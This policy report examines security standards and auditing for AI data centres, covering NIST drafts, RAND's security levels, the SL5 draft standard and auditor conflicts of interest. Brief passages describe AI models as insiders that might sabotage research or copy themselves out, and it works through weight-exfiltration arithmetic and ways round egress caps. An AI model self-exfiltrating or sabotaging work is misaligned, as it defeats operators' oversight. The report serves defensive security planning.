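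Detection tools built for office networks may not cope with the data rates in an AI data centre. If each of Northfield's 20,000 servers sends 400 gigabits a second to its neighbours, the total is about a petabyte every second, far more than anyone could store and search. The auditor should ask what share of the traffic the security team can see, then copy a dummy file the size of a checkpoint out of storage and measure how long the alarm takes. It should also ask who has the authority to stop a training run at three in the morning. Stopping a run wastes expensive computing time, and a security team that has never rehearsed the decision will probably hesitate.

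The last of the six gaps is in physical security. The Foundation found that, outside classified sites, data centre standards rarely require enough protection against eavesdroppers who pick up the radio signals that electronics leak. A certificate from the shielding supplier is weak evidence of protection, since a badly fitted door or a new cable hole can let signals through. To test the shielding, a specialist would have to run a known workload on the servers and measure what a receiver picks up outside the walls.

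The Foundation also found that the industry has no common vocabulary for events such as weight theft or checkpoint tampering. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST and the security agencies NSA and CISA, has since provided part of one, along with ten voluntary practices. ("Super intelligence" has been the US government's official term for artificial intelligence since an executive order of 29 September 2026.) The document defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach the operator's limits. The definition excludes actions that an attacker directed, so it would not cover a foreign agency's theft of model weights. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists an update of NIST's general guide to incident response among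 its future work.

For now, developers and operators either treat a training cluster as an ordinary data centre or devise their own controls. A customer has no good way to compare two such sets of controls, even if an auditor has tested both. The Foundation recommends an overlay, a document that adds to or changes the controls of an existing standard for a particular kind of system. It suggests starting from SP 800-53's set of controls for high-impact systems. The overlay would state where those controls don't fit an AI cluster and what to do instead.

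### NIST's draft on AI data centres

NIST's July 2026 draft, SP 800-239, is an early step towards security requirements written for AI data centres. The US government's AI Action Plan called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres, and NIST's *Securing AI Data Center* describes a July workshop as part of the effort to develop them.

Guo and Tomlinson compare AI data centres with scientific supercomputers and list the threats that are new or worse. Some arise because tenants share hardware. A tenant might break out of a virtual machine and reach the underlying server. If the operator does not properly clear an accelerator's memory between jobs, the next tenant may be able to read the previous tenant's data. An auditor can test for this by writing a distinctive pattern into the memory, ending the job, and searching for the pattern from another account.

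Other risks arise from scale. Chips with defects that factory tests missed sometimes produce wrong results without any error message. Guo and Tomlinson suggest software checks, hardware screening and redundancy. These would also help against sabotage, because subtle tampering with a model may at first look like the effect of a faulty chip. Some developers train one model across several sites, which gives attackers long-distance cables to tap. The draft also counts AI agents as potential insiders, since they act on their own inside the network.

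The recommendations are fairly general. Operators should log users' prompts and the model's answers, partly to catch distillation, in which an attacker trains a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. They should authenticate every user, device and program continuously instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network. Confidential computing, which processes data inside a protected part of the chip, would keep that data from the operator's administrators. A person should approve any model before it goes into production. When a server fails, the system should recompute only the lost work, so one fault does not stop the whole run.

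These are sensible, but an auditor could not pass or fail Northfield on them. "Log users' queries" does not specify which fields to record, how long to keep them or who reviews them. NIST's page for the draft lists no families of SP 800-53 controls. Guo and Tomlinson describe their work as groundwork and acknowledge that AI data centres lack established standards, guidelines and best practices. They intend to build on NIST's documents for supercomputers, where a description of the architecture and threats (SP 800-223) came before an overlay of controls (SP 800-234). If NIST follows the same path here, it has yet to publish the controls that auditors can use.

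NIST accepted comments on Guo and Tomlinson's draft until 25 September 2026. No final version seems to have appeared by early December, and the parallel effort on the rest of the facility does not seem to have produced a public draft. Tomlinson also gave a separate talk at the workshop on a framework for an AI data centre security standard, according to the agenda (NIST, 2026). Tomlinson works at the NIST centre then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

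### NIST's overlays and RAND's SL3 standard

A second NIST project, formerly called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS), might fill some of the gaps. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, it became COSIS on 20 October 2026 under the September executive order. The project is to produce overlays for five situations: using generative AI, using and fine-tuning predictive AI (models that forecast or classify), running a single AI agent, running several agents together, and developing AI systems.

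The overlay for developers matters most to a data centre that trains models. NIST (2026) plans to publish it as NISTIR 8605C, one of a series of five reports. So far, the project has released only a concept paper, in August 2025, and an annotated outline for predictive AI, in January 2026. The overlays are meant to protect AI systems and their components, such as training data, model weights and configuration settings. Northfield's auditor could eventually use an overlay as guidance on how a developer should restrict access to its weights, but it is unlikely to cover the walls, chillers or guards.

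RAND has been working on a standard for SL3, the level at which a system can probably thwart cybercrime syndicates and insiders. Jair Aguirre of RAND presented it at the July workshop, but RAND does not appear to have published the text. An SL3 standard would probably be useful sooner than one for SL5, since far more companies could hope to meet it. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), no company had reached SL3 by July 2025.

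Without precise standards, AI developers refer to RAND's levels loosely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer's promise of security "generally aligned" with a RAND level as vague. The developer said it was adopting RAND's goals and principles, not its lists of measures. Auditors cannot check general alignment with a principle the way they can check a specific measure, such as the removal of personal devices from a server hall.

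### The SL5 draft standard

The most detailed public requirements come from the SL5 Task Force, whose draft version 0.1 appeared in March 2026. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it as an overlay on SP 800-53, with input from security staff at AI developers, data centre companies and government. The overlay is partial and starts with measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, because a company cannot add them quickly once it needs them. Later versions are meant to build on the US Defense Department's rules for cloud services that hold secret information.

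The draft is meant to defend against a leading state running a top-priority operation, the class of attacker that RAND assigns to SL5. It is written mainly for a developer close to fully automating its own AI research. The draft argues that a model would then be worth more for the research it does inside the company than for what customers pay to use it, so rival states would have strong reasons to steal or disable it. The requirements protect models above a threshold that the company sets, the research and software behind them, and their inputs and outputs. The draft also lists the models themselves as a possible insider threat, since a model might sabotage research or try to copy itself to outside systems. Version 0.1 has no measures specifically against that, although many of its defences against spies would help.

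The protected network has no connection to outside networks. It can cover several sites, including researchers' offices, if encrypted links join them. Each link needs at least two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic.

This network contains smaller areas called weight enclaves. Any system that reads the weights directly, whether to train the model, run it or study its workings, must be in one. Each enclave must be within a single building and have no direct network link to another enclave. Only software that the company has tested and cryptographically signed may run in an enclave, and nobody may write and run code there interactively. Researchers, and AI models doing research, can test new code in confined environments elsewhere in the protected network.

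The accelerators in an enclave should protect the weights even from the server they are plugged into. They would decrypt data only inside the chip, encrypt everything they send to other chips, and reject unsigned firmware. Thiergart and colleagues note that current products fall short. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on the server's main processor for some of this protection, and vendors do not claim that their commercial designs resist physical attacks. Chip designers need to know about such features years ahead, so developers would have to press for them long before ordering.

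The building rules adapt Intelligence Community Directive 705, which governs the rooms where US agencies handle their most sensitive intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier, without windows unless a safety code requires them. The rules ban wireless devices, cameras and microphones. Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if protected material is in the open, and within 15 minutes if it is locked away. The shielded racks must weaken radio signals by 100 decibels across a wide range of frequencies, which cuts their power by a factor of ten billion. Cables that carry enclave traffic out of the secure area must run in hardened, alarmed conduit even when the traffic is encrypted, whereas the rules for government secure rooms require such conduit only for unencrypted traffic.

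The company assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels. All staff fill in a long disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances, and the company also interviews staff at the top two levels and their references. It repeats the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Staff at the third level must report foreign contacts, those at the fourth must give notice of travel, and those at the fifth accept restrictions on where they work after they leave.

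For the supply chain, the draft mostly applies NIST's existing guidance in SP 800-161. The company keeps a list of suppliers ranked by how critical they are, passes its security requirements down to subcontractors, and tests a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. More unusually, the draft treats incoming data like incoming hardware. Everything from outside waits in a separate staging area until software has screened it for attempts to poison or manipulate a model. People review what the software flags, but according to the draft, the best available screening does not work against sophisticated attackers.

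They are similarly open about other weak points:

| Part of the draft | Questions that Thiergart and colleagues call open |
|---|---|
| Network | Whether encrypted long-distance links can withstand state attackers; what limits to set on outgoing data |
| Weight enclaves | Whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building; whether suitable accelerators will exist in time |
| Building | How much shielding racks need; how to separate shared power, cooling and fire suppression; whether a company's own accreditation gives real assurance |
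| Staff | Whether private vetting is enough without government help; how to screen non-US citizens to the same standard; how much monitoring is feasible in states with strict privacy laws |
| Supply chain | Whether anyone can reliably detect poisoned data; how to test the detection tools |

Whether the standard would work depends largely on the answers to these questions. For instance, if private vetting cannot catch a trained spy, the rule that two vetted people must always be present offers much less protection, because a state with years to prepare might place two spies.

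### What a limit on outgoing data can do

The draft's strongest protection against weight theft is a cap, built into the hardware, on how fast data can leave an enclave. Nobody has to notice the theft for the cap to work. For a file of S bytes and a link that carries R bits per second, the copying time in seconds is:

t = 8S / R

At 1 gigabit per second, a thief could copy two terabytes of model weights (16 trillion bits) in about 4.4 hours. At 1 megabit per second, copying them would take about 185 days, by which time the developer may have found the intruder or replaced the model.

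At roughly four bytes per token, a megabit per second carries about 31,000 tokens a second, or some 600 simultaneous conversations at 50 tokens a second each. That could be enough for a research team but not for a public service with millions of users. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving capacity by sending only the model's final answer, without its intermediate reasoning.

The 185-day figure also assumes that the thief copies uncompressed weights from a single enclave. If the thief can first compress the weights to a quarter of their size, at some cost in quality, the time falls to 46 days. If ten enclaves hold the same model and the thief has broken into all of them, taking a different tenth of the uncompressed weights from each cuts the time to less than 19 days. An auditor should therefore add up the limits on every enclave that holds a copy. The draft gives no figure for the cap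 and leaves each company to set its own, so two companies could both claim to comply even if one's limit were a hundred times the other's. The auditor would need to know the number, confirm that software cannot change it, look for any cable that bypasses the device, and try to send a large dummy file through it.

Besides doing nothing against sabotage or poisoned data, the cap misses several kinds of theft:

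- Large transfers between enclaves have to travel on encrypted disks, and a person can carry a disk out of the building.
- An encryption key is tiny. A 256-bit key crosses the 1-megabit link in about a quarter of a millisecond, and a thief who already has an encrypted disk may need nothing else.
- Research ideas are small too. RAND's work on algorithmic insights stresses that they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's expertise, which makes them much harder to contain than weights.
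- In 30 days the link could carry about 80 billion tokens of the model's answers. An attacker who got those out of the wider network could use them for distillation.

The cap also conflicts with how some developers train models. Guo and Tomlinson describe Microsoft's dedicated fibre network, which lets several sites work on one model almost in real time. Under the SL5 draft, enclaves at different sites could exchange large amounts of data only by moving disks. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this may make training across sites infeasible, and speculate that couriers could instead carry the updates once a day.

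### Who should accredit the facility

Under Directive 705, a government official accredits a secure room, but the SL5 draft leaves the decision to the company's own security chief.

There are practical reasons for the choice. US agencies accredit secure rooms for classified work, so a company that only wants to protect its own model has no obvious official to ask. Creating such a role could take years, but the task force wants developers to be able to switch on SL5 protection within six months of deciding to. The company's security chief knows the building and can inspect it any day. Mitch and colleagues, who compared ways of governing AI security for RAND, saw a similar advantage in industry-led certification, because companies may follow rules more willingly if they helped to write them, and the rules are more likely to suit how the work is done.

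But a security chief works for executives who are racing against other developers. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, first author of RAND's 2024 report, points out that a company bears only part of the harm if its security fails. Suppose a foreign state plants a hidden weakness in a model and saves it for a war. The weakness doesn't affect the company's profits in peacetime, so the company has little financial reason to spend heavily on finding it. Nevo also notes that a company is at a disadvantage if it spends heavily on security and its rivals do not. A security chief who refused to accredit a finished building worth billions would face heavy pressure to reconsider.

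Governments can also test security and vet people in ways that companies cannot. Nevo proposes quarterly exercises in which US intelligence and military hackers use secret software flaws, break-ins and deception to attack important AI systems, because commercial testers cannot reproduce the methods of a leading state. Companies also have to rely on lawful private sources for background checks.

Mitch and colleagues studied seven US security regimes, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed experts. They rated government-enforced standards high for security and likely compliance, but poor at limiting the burden on industry. Self-regulation got the opposite ratings. Industry-led certification scored medium-low for security and compliance, even though it includes a third-party audit, which the SL5 draft does not require. These ratings are the researchers'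 judgements, not measured breach rates, but they fit the incentives Nevo describes.

For claims of SL5, the case for government accreditation is stronger than the case for self-accreditation. SL5 means resisting attackers whose methods are mostly secret, and a company's security chief cannot know whether the building would withstand them. Self-accreditation is more defensible as a temporary step, because it would let a developer build to the right specification now and a government inspect the site later without requiring structural changes. The government could provide some help sooner. Mitch and colleagues suggest giving AI developers more access to government penetration tests and vetting programmes, which would not require a new regulator. An outside auditor could also help, although one paid by the company would have a conflict of interest too.

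### Cost, speed and feasibility

Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would require tens of billions of dollars. Few companies would spend that much on protection their competitors lack, so Nevo wants the US government to own the facilities and private partners to run them, as they do the Energy Department's national laboratories. Taxpayers would provide the money in stages, which would reduce the risk of wasting it. The first stages would be a feasibility study and then small pilot sites that run models but do not train them. A pilot site could also protect a model whose importance became clear only after training.

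Researchers may object more to the delays. In a weight enclave, a researcher who wants to try a small change to a training program has to wait for testing and a signature, while a rival's researcher can run it immediately. The developer's framework discussed in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* recommends SL4 for models that can automate much of AI research, but stresses that the whole field must adopt it together. Thiergart and colleagues answer that most experiments can take place outside the enclaves, where the rules on new code are looser. Nevo adds that developing the tools for SL5 does not in itself slow AI progress, because nobody has to use them until the need is clear. This is a fair point about preparation, but it doesn't show how much the protection would slow research once in use, and no developer has yet published a trial that measures this.

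Some security specialists doubt that any private organisation could keep out a leading state for long, or that developers would accept this much isolation. The best answer so far is RAND's August 2026 design for SL5 data centres that only run finished models. It uses links that physically can carry data in only one direction, strict separation between parts of the system, and mathematical proofs that critical components behave as specified. RAND considers the technology proven but recommends detailed design work and prototypes, so the complete system has not yet faced a real attacker. The design also does not address the task force's harder problem of securing a model while hundreds of researchers keep changing it.

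SL5 may come too late even if it is feasible. The task force is aiming for 2028 or 2029, and its draft cites OpenAI as expecting automated AI researchers by 2028. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the task force, judges in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that developers will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5 on the present course.

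## Auditors paid by the companies they audit

A federal agency will rely on Northfield's audit, but Northfield's operator chose the audit firm, pays its fees, and decides which documents the auditors see and which rooms they enter. The operator can replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one next year. The agency may not notice for years that an auditor is lenient, because a security weakness does no visible harm until somebody exploits it.

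Suppose the audit is worth $300,000 a year and the firm hopes to keep the client for five years. The firm could then lose $1.5 million by being difficult. This pressure can weaken the audit without anyone lying. NIST's guidance leaves the depth of testing largely to judgement, so an auditor can accept the day-shift manager's account without interviewing the night shift, or grade the laptop problem as moderate instead of high.

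An audit firm also has a reputation to protect, and a scandal could hurt it far more than losing one client. But this only keeps firms careful if the people who read their reports can tell a careful audit from a careless one, and most see too little to judge. Even a tenant that gets a SOC 2 report never sees the interviews and samples behind it. If customers accept any clean report, an operator has good reason to buy the cheapest one.

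### The review of Microsoft's GCC High

FedRAMP's review of Microsoft's Government Community Cloud High (GCC High) shows how these pressures can work. GCC High is a version of Office 365 for sensitive government data. ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom, reconstructed the review from internal memos, emails, meeting minutes, and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

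Microsoft hired an audit firm to assess GCC High, as FedRAMP's rules required, and the Justice Department then evaluated it too. Melinda Rogers, the department's deputy chief information officer, approved the product in early 2020, and the department soon began using it. FedRAMP's public marketplace listed it as "in process", which helped Microsoft advertise it. FedRAMP's own reviewers received the application in April 2020.

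The reviewers asked for data-flow diagrams, which show the servers that data passes through and where it is encrypted. Without them, a reviewer cannot tell whether an intruder on a particular server would find readable files. Microsoft said drawing them for every service in GCC High would be too hard, so the reviewers asked it to start with the email service, Exchange Online. Months later, Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that left out where data is encrypted and decrypted. Members of the FedRAMP team said Amazon and Google routinely supplied this kind of detail.

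Coalfire and its replacement, Kratos, apparently had the same trouble when they audited Microsoft. According to a former reviewer, both firms told FedRAMP privately in 2020 that it was "difficult to impossible" to get the information they needed for a proper assessment. FedRAMP had encouraged audit firms to pass on criticism in confidence if they were unwilling to raise it with their clients or put it in their official reports. It also thought Kratos should press Microsoft harder, and put Kratos on a corrective action plan under which the firm could eventually have lost its accreditation.

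The talks lasted three years. FedRAMP gave Microsoft a template for the diagrams, but one former reviewer said the team "never got past Exchange". In the summer of 2023, the White House called FedRAMP about a break-in by Chinese state hackers at GCC, a cheaper Microsoft service that FedRAMP had already authorised. That October, Brian Conrad, FedRAMP's interim director, ended the GCC High review. He wrote to Microsoft that the staff had spent 480 hours on it and held 18 technical sessions but still lacked the diagrams. Microsoft would have to start again if it wanted an authorisation.

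By then many customers depended on the product. Agencies could use GCC High while FedRAMP reviewed it, and the Justice Department's approval encouraged others to adopt it. Microsoft also sold it to defence contractors such as Boeing, and some contractors began to worry that using a service without FedRAMP authorisation broke Pentagon rules. Two people who attended a meeting in December 2023 said Rogers sat with Microsoft's representative and criticised FedRAMP's work. Microsoft hired Rogers in 2025 and says the hiring has "absolutely no connection" with the decisions on GCC High.

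FedRAMP's new director, Pete Waterman, restarted the review in the summer of 2024 with a different team. The team set the diagrams aside and tried to examine Microsoft's evidence directly, but got through only Exchange Online and Teams. In those two services, it found fundamental problems in how Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and how promptly it fixed them. The team reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture", but also noted that a refusal would affect the agencies already using the product. On 26 December 2024, FedRAMP authorised GCC High on condition of continued oversight, and attached a report warning agencies of the product's deficiencies and unknown risks.

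### The replies, and what the case establishes

Microsoft disputes much of this account. John Bergin, its liaison with FedRAMP, accepted that the drawings were never exactly what the reviewers wanted but blamed the lack of a standard for such drawings. The company says it provided comprehensive documentation, never received the 2024 team's criticisms, and knows of no private warnings from its auditors. In *Built on Trust*, a public reply, Microsoft vice president Lorimer (2026) calls the reporting flawed and the review exhaustive. Lorimer describes repeated exchanges with reviewers as normal for a large cloud service, and a repair plan for the remaining problems as standard practice.

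Kratos stands by its assessment and "absolutely refutes" that it would sign off on a product it could not fully vet. It says Microsoft submitted every diagram FedRAMP requires, and that its own conversations with FedRAMP were open collaboration, not a back channel. Kratos disagreed with the corrective action plan but gave some of its assessors more training. Coalfire declined to answer questions.

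The General Services Administration (GSA), the agency that houses FedRAMP, did not answer ProPublica's questions about GCC High. It said that the payment system creates no inherent conflict of interest for professional auditors who meet their ethical and contractual duties, and that auditors should record any problem as a formal finding. The GSA also said that FedRAMP's role is to give agencies enough information to judge the risk, not to determine whether a service is secure enough.

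Conrad's email and the 2024 summary, both internal documents, show that two teams of government reviewers could not satisfy themselves that the product was secure. The evidence for the private warnings is weaker, because it comes from a former reviewer whose account conflicts with Kratos's. ProPublica does not report a breach of GCC High that a better review would have prevented, but it found that Microsoft's written security plan did not mention the China-based engineers who helped maintain the system.

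Bergin also argued that FedRAMP decides which firms may audit and should therefore accept their answers. The argument has some merit, since a provider cannot plan if FedRAMP gives little weight to a recognised auditor's verdict. But it depends on the auditors having been free to be strict, which FedRAMP doubted.

The case also suggests that changing who pays the auditor would not have been enough. FedRAMP's reviewers took no money from Microsoft and pressed it for years, but gave way because agencies by then depended on the product. The Justice Department, which should have wanted the strictest review, would have taken the blame if FedRAMP had refused. An agency that moves its work to Northfield could end up in the same position, especially if no other site has enough spare accelerators.

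FedRAMP now has fewer people to resist such pressure. According to ProPublica, it has roughly two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade. It is also trying to certify services faster. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reports that more 20x certifications will follow the one that the AI company Perplexity received in November. Agencies often lack the staff to review services thoroughly themselves, so they depend more on the audit firms that providers hire.

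### The allegations against Delve

No government body reviews the work of SOC 2 auditors. In March 2026, an anonymous writer accused the start-up Delve of exploiting this (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*). Delve sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and other audits. DeepDelver, who works for a former Delve customer, alleged that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions itself and that willing audit firms signed them.

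The main evidence is a set of 575 files linked from a Delve spreadsheet that was open to the public. DeepDelver counted 494 SOC 2 reports among them, 259 of which were Type II, and searched the text for distinctive phrases. One sentence about scanning devices appeared in 493 of the 494 reports, and another with a grammatical mistake appeared in 492. According to DeepDelver, all 259 Type II reports had the same test procedures and conclusions, including a sentence with a missing verb.

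All 259 also stated that the company had made no significant changes to people or their roles during the period, so the auditor could not test the control on announcing such changes. This sentence almost certainly came from a template. If 95% of companies go three months without such a change, and each case is independent, the chance that all 259 did is 0.95^259, or about two in a million. Even at 99%, the chance is only 7%.

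But both sides call the leaked files drafts, and a template sentence in a draft does not prove that the auditor left it in the final report or skipped the tests. DeepDelver replies that some drafts contained the auditor's conclusions before the customer had described its own systems. The drafts alone cannot show whether the auditors then signed them unchanged. If they did, that would be hard to reconcile with independent testing.

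Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denies the allegations and says that the company only provides software and draft reports, while independent licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final versions. Delve says the auditors supply the templates, and that reports overlap because companies follow the same standards. This is a reasonable explanation for similar lists of controls, but a weaker one for identical test results. Delve also denies supplying fake evidence, such as minutes of board meetings that never took place, and says these documents are templates for customers to revise.

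In a later statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, apologised to customers and said the company had fallen short of its own standards. Kaushik said Delve was removing audit firms that did not meet those standards, stopping any automation that touched audit work, and offering free repeat audits. These steps are not an admission of fraud, and Kaushik described the posts as a mix of fabricated claims and selective evidence, and said an attacker had bought Delve's product under false pretences to steal the data.

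Hills reported that Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, asked it to leave because trust had broken down. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reported that several customers said they were moving to rivals. But Corporate Compliance Insights stressed that the allegations were unproven, and no court, regulator or professional body appears to have published a finding on them by early December 2026.

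The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) has responded to the wider problem without naming Delve. In an interview in the Journal of Accountancy, *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, an AICPA official said some software vendors were allegedly promising clean opinions and drafting boilerplate reports for accountants who had done none of the work. The official added that most companies hire credible firms.

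A customer can make a few checks itself. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) suggests asking whether the auditor designed its own tests, whether it received conclusions that someone else had drafted, and how many clients it audits a year. Northfield's AI developer could also ask other tenants for reports from the same auditor and look for identical test results for very different companies, which would be a bad sign.

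### Whether audits make anyone safer

There is little direct evidence on whether security audits prevent breaches, because companies choose whether to seek certification and victims keep many breaches secret. The British government reports that organisations with the controls of Cyber Essentials, its basic certification scheme, make 92% fewer insurance claims. This probably overstates the effect, because companies that seek certification are likely to be more careful anyway. Cyber Essentials is also designed to stop common attacks, so the figure provides almost no evidence about defence against a foreign state.

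Certification can also attract untrustworthy companies. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, the economist Benjamin Edelman compared websites that paid TRUSTe for a privacy seal with other sites. Automated tests for problems such as spam and malicious software rated 5.4% of the certified sites untrustworthy, against 2.5% of the rest. Edelman argues that dubious sites gain most from a seal, so they seek it eagerly if the certifier is lenient. A FedRAMP assessment is much more thorough than the checks behind a website seal, but a weak data centre audit could attract dubious operators for the same reason.

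Credit ratings provide better evidence on whether it matters who pays. The rating agency Standard & Poor's charged investors for its ratings of company bonds until 1974, when it began charging the companies, as its rival Moody's already did. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) found that Moody's gave higher ratings to the same bonds before the switch. Afterwards, Standard & Poor's ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

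The strongest study is *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. The researchers randomly chose some of 473 plants for a new system. They assigned auditors to these plants at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other staff to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy.

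Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, when the true figure was 59%. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The better audits also led the plants to reduce their pollution.

The experiment changed several things together, so it cannot fully separate the effect of the central fund from that of the repeat measurements. Repeating a security audit is also a weaker check than measuring chimney smoke again with an instrument, because the second team may miss a fault by looking in a different place. Even so, the result is good evidence that a professional auditor chosen and paid by the client can be badly wrong in the client's favour. No comparable experiment seems to exist for security audits.

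### Which remedies would work

For Northfield, the Gujarat system would mean that operators pay into a fund, and FedRAMP or another public body draws an auditor from a list of qualified firms. The operator could no longer reward a lenient firm with another contract. Few firms may know how to test accelerator firmware or the networks between the chips, so a purely random draw could pick one that doesn't. The public body would also need enough staff and some independence from officials who want computing capacity quickly. For SOC 2, a group of large customers or an insurer would have to play this role.

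Even an assigned auditor could have failed to get Microsoft's diagrams, so the approving body needs a deadline after which missing evidence counts as a failure. It also needs to limit how widely agencies may use a service before that deadline. It should publish an example of the evidence it expects, which would answer Bergin's complaint about the lack of a standard.

Rotation, in which the client has to change auditors every few years, is a weaker remedy. It may bring in people who question old habits, but the client still chooses and pays them. Microsoft had already replaced Coalfire with Kratos, and by the former reviewer's account both met the same obstacle. A new firm also has to learn a complicated site from scratch. In a study of compulsory rotation of financial auditors in Italy, Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015) found that the quality of audited earnings was lower in the first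 three years after a change than later.

Confidential reporting gave FedRAMP information it might not otherwise have had, but an agency that read only the official assessment would not have learned of it. People who had worked with FedRAMP conceded that these private reports undermined the point of having independent assessors. The assessor's official summary should therefore list anything the assessor asked for and did not get, and any disagreements with the provider. A private warning would then be a last resort for auditors who fear retaliation, and should lead to a formal inquiry.

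Repeat audits can catch a careless firm if the second team returns to the site, but peer review, the accountants' existing system, mostly examines the first auditor's files. A copied report can look fine on its own. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that a reviewer who reads a single SOC 2 file will often miss the problem, and that reviewers who suspect one should often compare about five. If the reports, sample sizes and tests are identical, the work does not meet professional standards.

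Peer review has a conflict of interest of its own, because the audit firm selects its reviewer. In guidance on the programme, AICPA (2026) covers what a firm should ask when it does so. One of Delve's customers, in Scape's *Our response to the Delve compliance report*, pointed out that its auditor, Accorp, was peer-reviewed, but still sought a fresh independent review. (DeepDelver names Accorp as one of the two firms that audited nearly all of Delve's recent customers. Accorp denies any affiliation with Delve, according to Development Corporate.)

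Even a public regulator may see only part of the evidence. The PCAOB (2026), the US regulator of listed companies' auditors, notes in an inspection report that it has no direct access to the audited company's management or underlying books. A regulator with the same limits at Northfield could read the auditor's notes on 60 servers but could not open the servers to check them.

Legal liability and repeat audits depend on each other. Suppose an audit firm gains G by passing a client that should fail. A second team re-audits a share p of all audits and detects a false pass with probability d, and the firm then loses L in fines and lost business. A firm that cares only about money is better off being honest if:

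p × d × L > G

G here is the $1.5 million in future fees from Northfield. If the second team repeats one audit in ten and catches half of the false passes, the loss has to exceed $30 million, which could be more than a small audit firm is worth. If it repeats half of the audits and catches 80% of the false passes, the loss only has to exceed $3.75 million. Assigning auditors reduces G to almost zero, because being lenient no longer secures the next contract.

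American law already punishes some false statements about security. The False Claims Act lets the government recover money from contractors that knowingly deceive it, and since 2021 the Justice Department has had an initiative to use the act in cybersecurity cases. The department can also bring criminal charges, and in December 2025 it announced the indictment of a former Accenture employee who allegedly misled agencies about the security of a cloud platform and hid its faults from the auditors. The former employee has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors did not charge Accenture, which says it brought the matter to the government itself.

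These laws target deliberate deception, so they may not cover an auditor who asks too few questions. They also do little for customers who relied on the audit. When the US Securities and Exchange Commission charged the financial audit firm BF Borgers with fraud in 2024, some of the firm's clients had to hire a new auditor before they could file to sell shares, according to Winston & Strawn's *SEC Charges Audit Firm BF Borgers with Fraud*. If Northfield's audit firm collapsed in the same way, the agency would have to decide whether to keep its files at Northfield while another auditor repeated the work.

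A government that replaced a foreign auditor with a domestic one would still need most of these remedies. In the GCC High dispute, Microsoft, its two audit firms and the agencies were all American. A domestic auditor at Northfield would want the operator's next contract unless someone other than the operator assigned and paid it. It would also need the power to fail an operator that withheld evidence, and a second team would have to repeat some of its tests. Using a domestic auditor helps most with liability, because a country's courts can more easily act against a firm whose staff and assets are in that country.

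## What national control of a security standard consists of

National control of a security standard is a country's power to write, change, apply and enforce the standard without another country's consent. It consists of at least six powers, and a country can hold some of them without the others. A government that insists on domestic auditors, for example, has secured only one part of what politicians usually mean by control.

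### Six powers

Suppose Northfield's operator opens a second site in a country of ten million people that has no security standard for data centres. The country's tax office wants to use the site, so the government has to decide what to require and who will check it.

The government adopts ISO/IEC 27001 rather than writing its own standard. Committees of experts from national standards bodies write ISO/IEC 27001. At least two-thirds of the participating countries that vote must approve a new edition, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against it. A single country therefore cannot force or block a change.

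The government still decides which edition of the standard is binding. If its law names the 2022 edition, the requirements stay the same until the government amends the law, but if the law refers to the latest edition, a committee abroad can change what the operator must do. Naming an edition gives the government only limited independence, because accredited firms may stop certifying against it. Certificates for the 2013 edition expired at the end of October 2025 under an international timetable, so a country that had kept that edition in its law would have struggled to find an accredited firm to certify against it.

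Someone also has to accredit the auditors. The government can set up its own accreditation body or accept firms that a foreign body has accredited. Few people can test accelerator firmware, so a small country may have little choice but to rely on foreign accreditation.

An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate gives the tax office very little information. Officials who want the auditor's samples, interview notes and test results need a law or contract that entitles them to this raw evidence. FedRAMP had the power to refuse Microsoft's GCC High, but it never got the diagrams it needed to judge the product properly.

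The government can keep the approval decision even if foreigners wrote the standard and carried out the audit. It can reject a certified site, or withdraw its approval after a breach. This is probably the easiest power for a small country to keep, because it takes a few well-informed officials rather than an industry of auditors.

The last power is punishment, but fines and prosecutions work only if the company has staff, assets or customers within the country's reach. Losing the tax office's contract might hurt Northfield's operator more than a fine would.

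This country uses a foreign standard and perhaps foreign auditors, but its law lets it bar Northfield from government work immediately, without anyone else's approval. A country with its own 400-page standard but no law requiring compliance would lack that power.

### The United States

Companies around the world use NIST's detailed security standards, but the standards bind few American data centres because they are voluntary for private facilities. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) reported in April that data centre owners largely set their own security requirements, and that the Trump administration had shown no sign of wanting new ones specific to data centres. Operators must still obey general laws, such as state rules on reporting data breaches, and the terms of their contracts.

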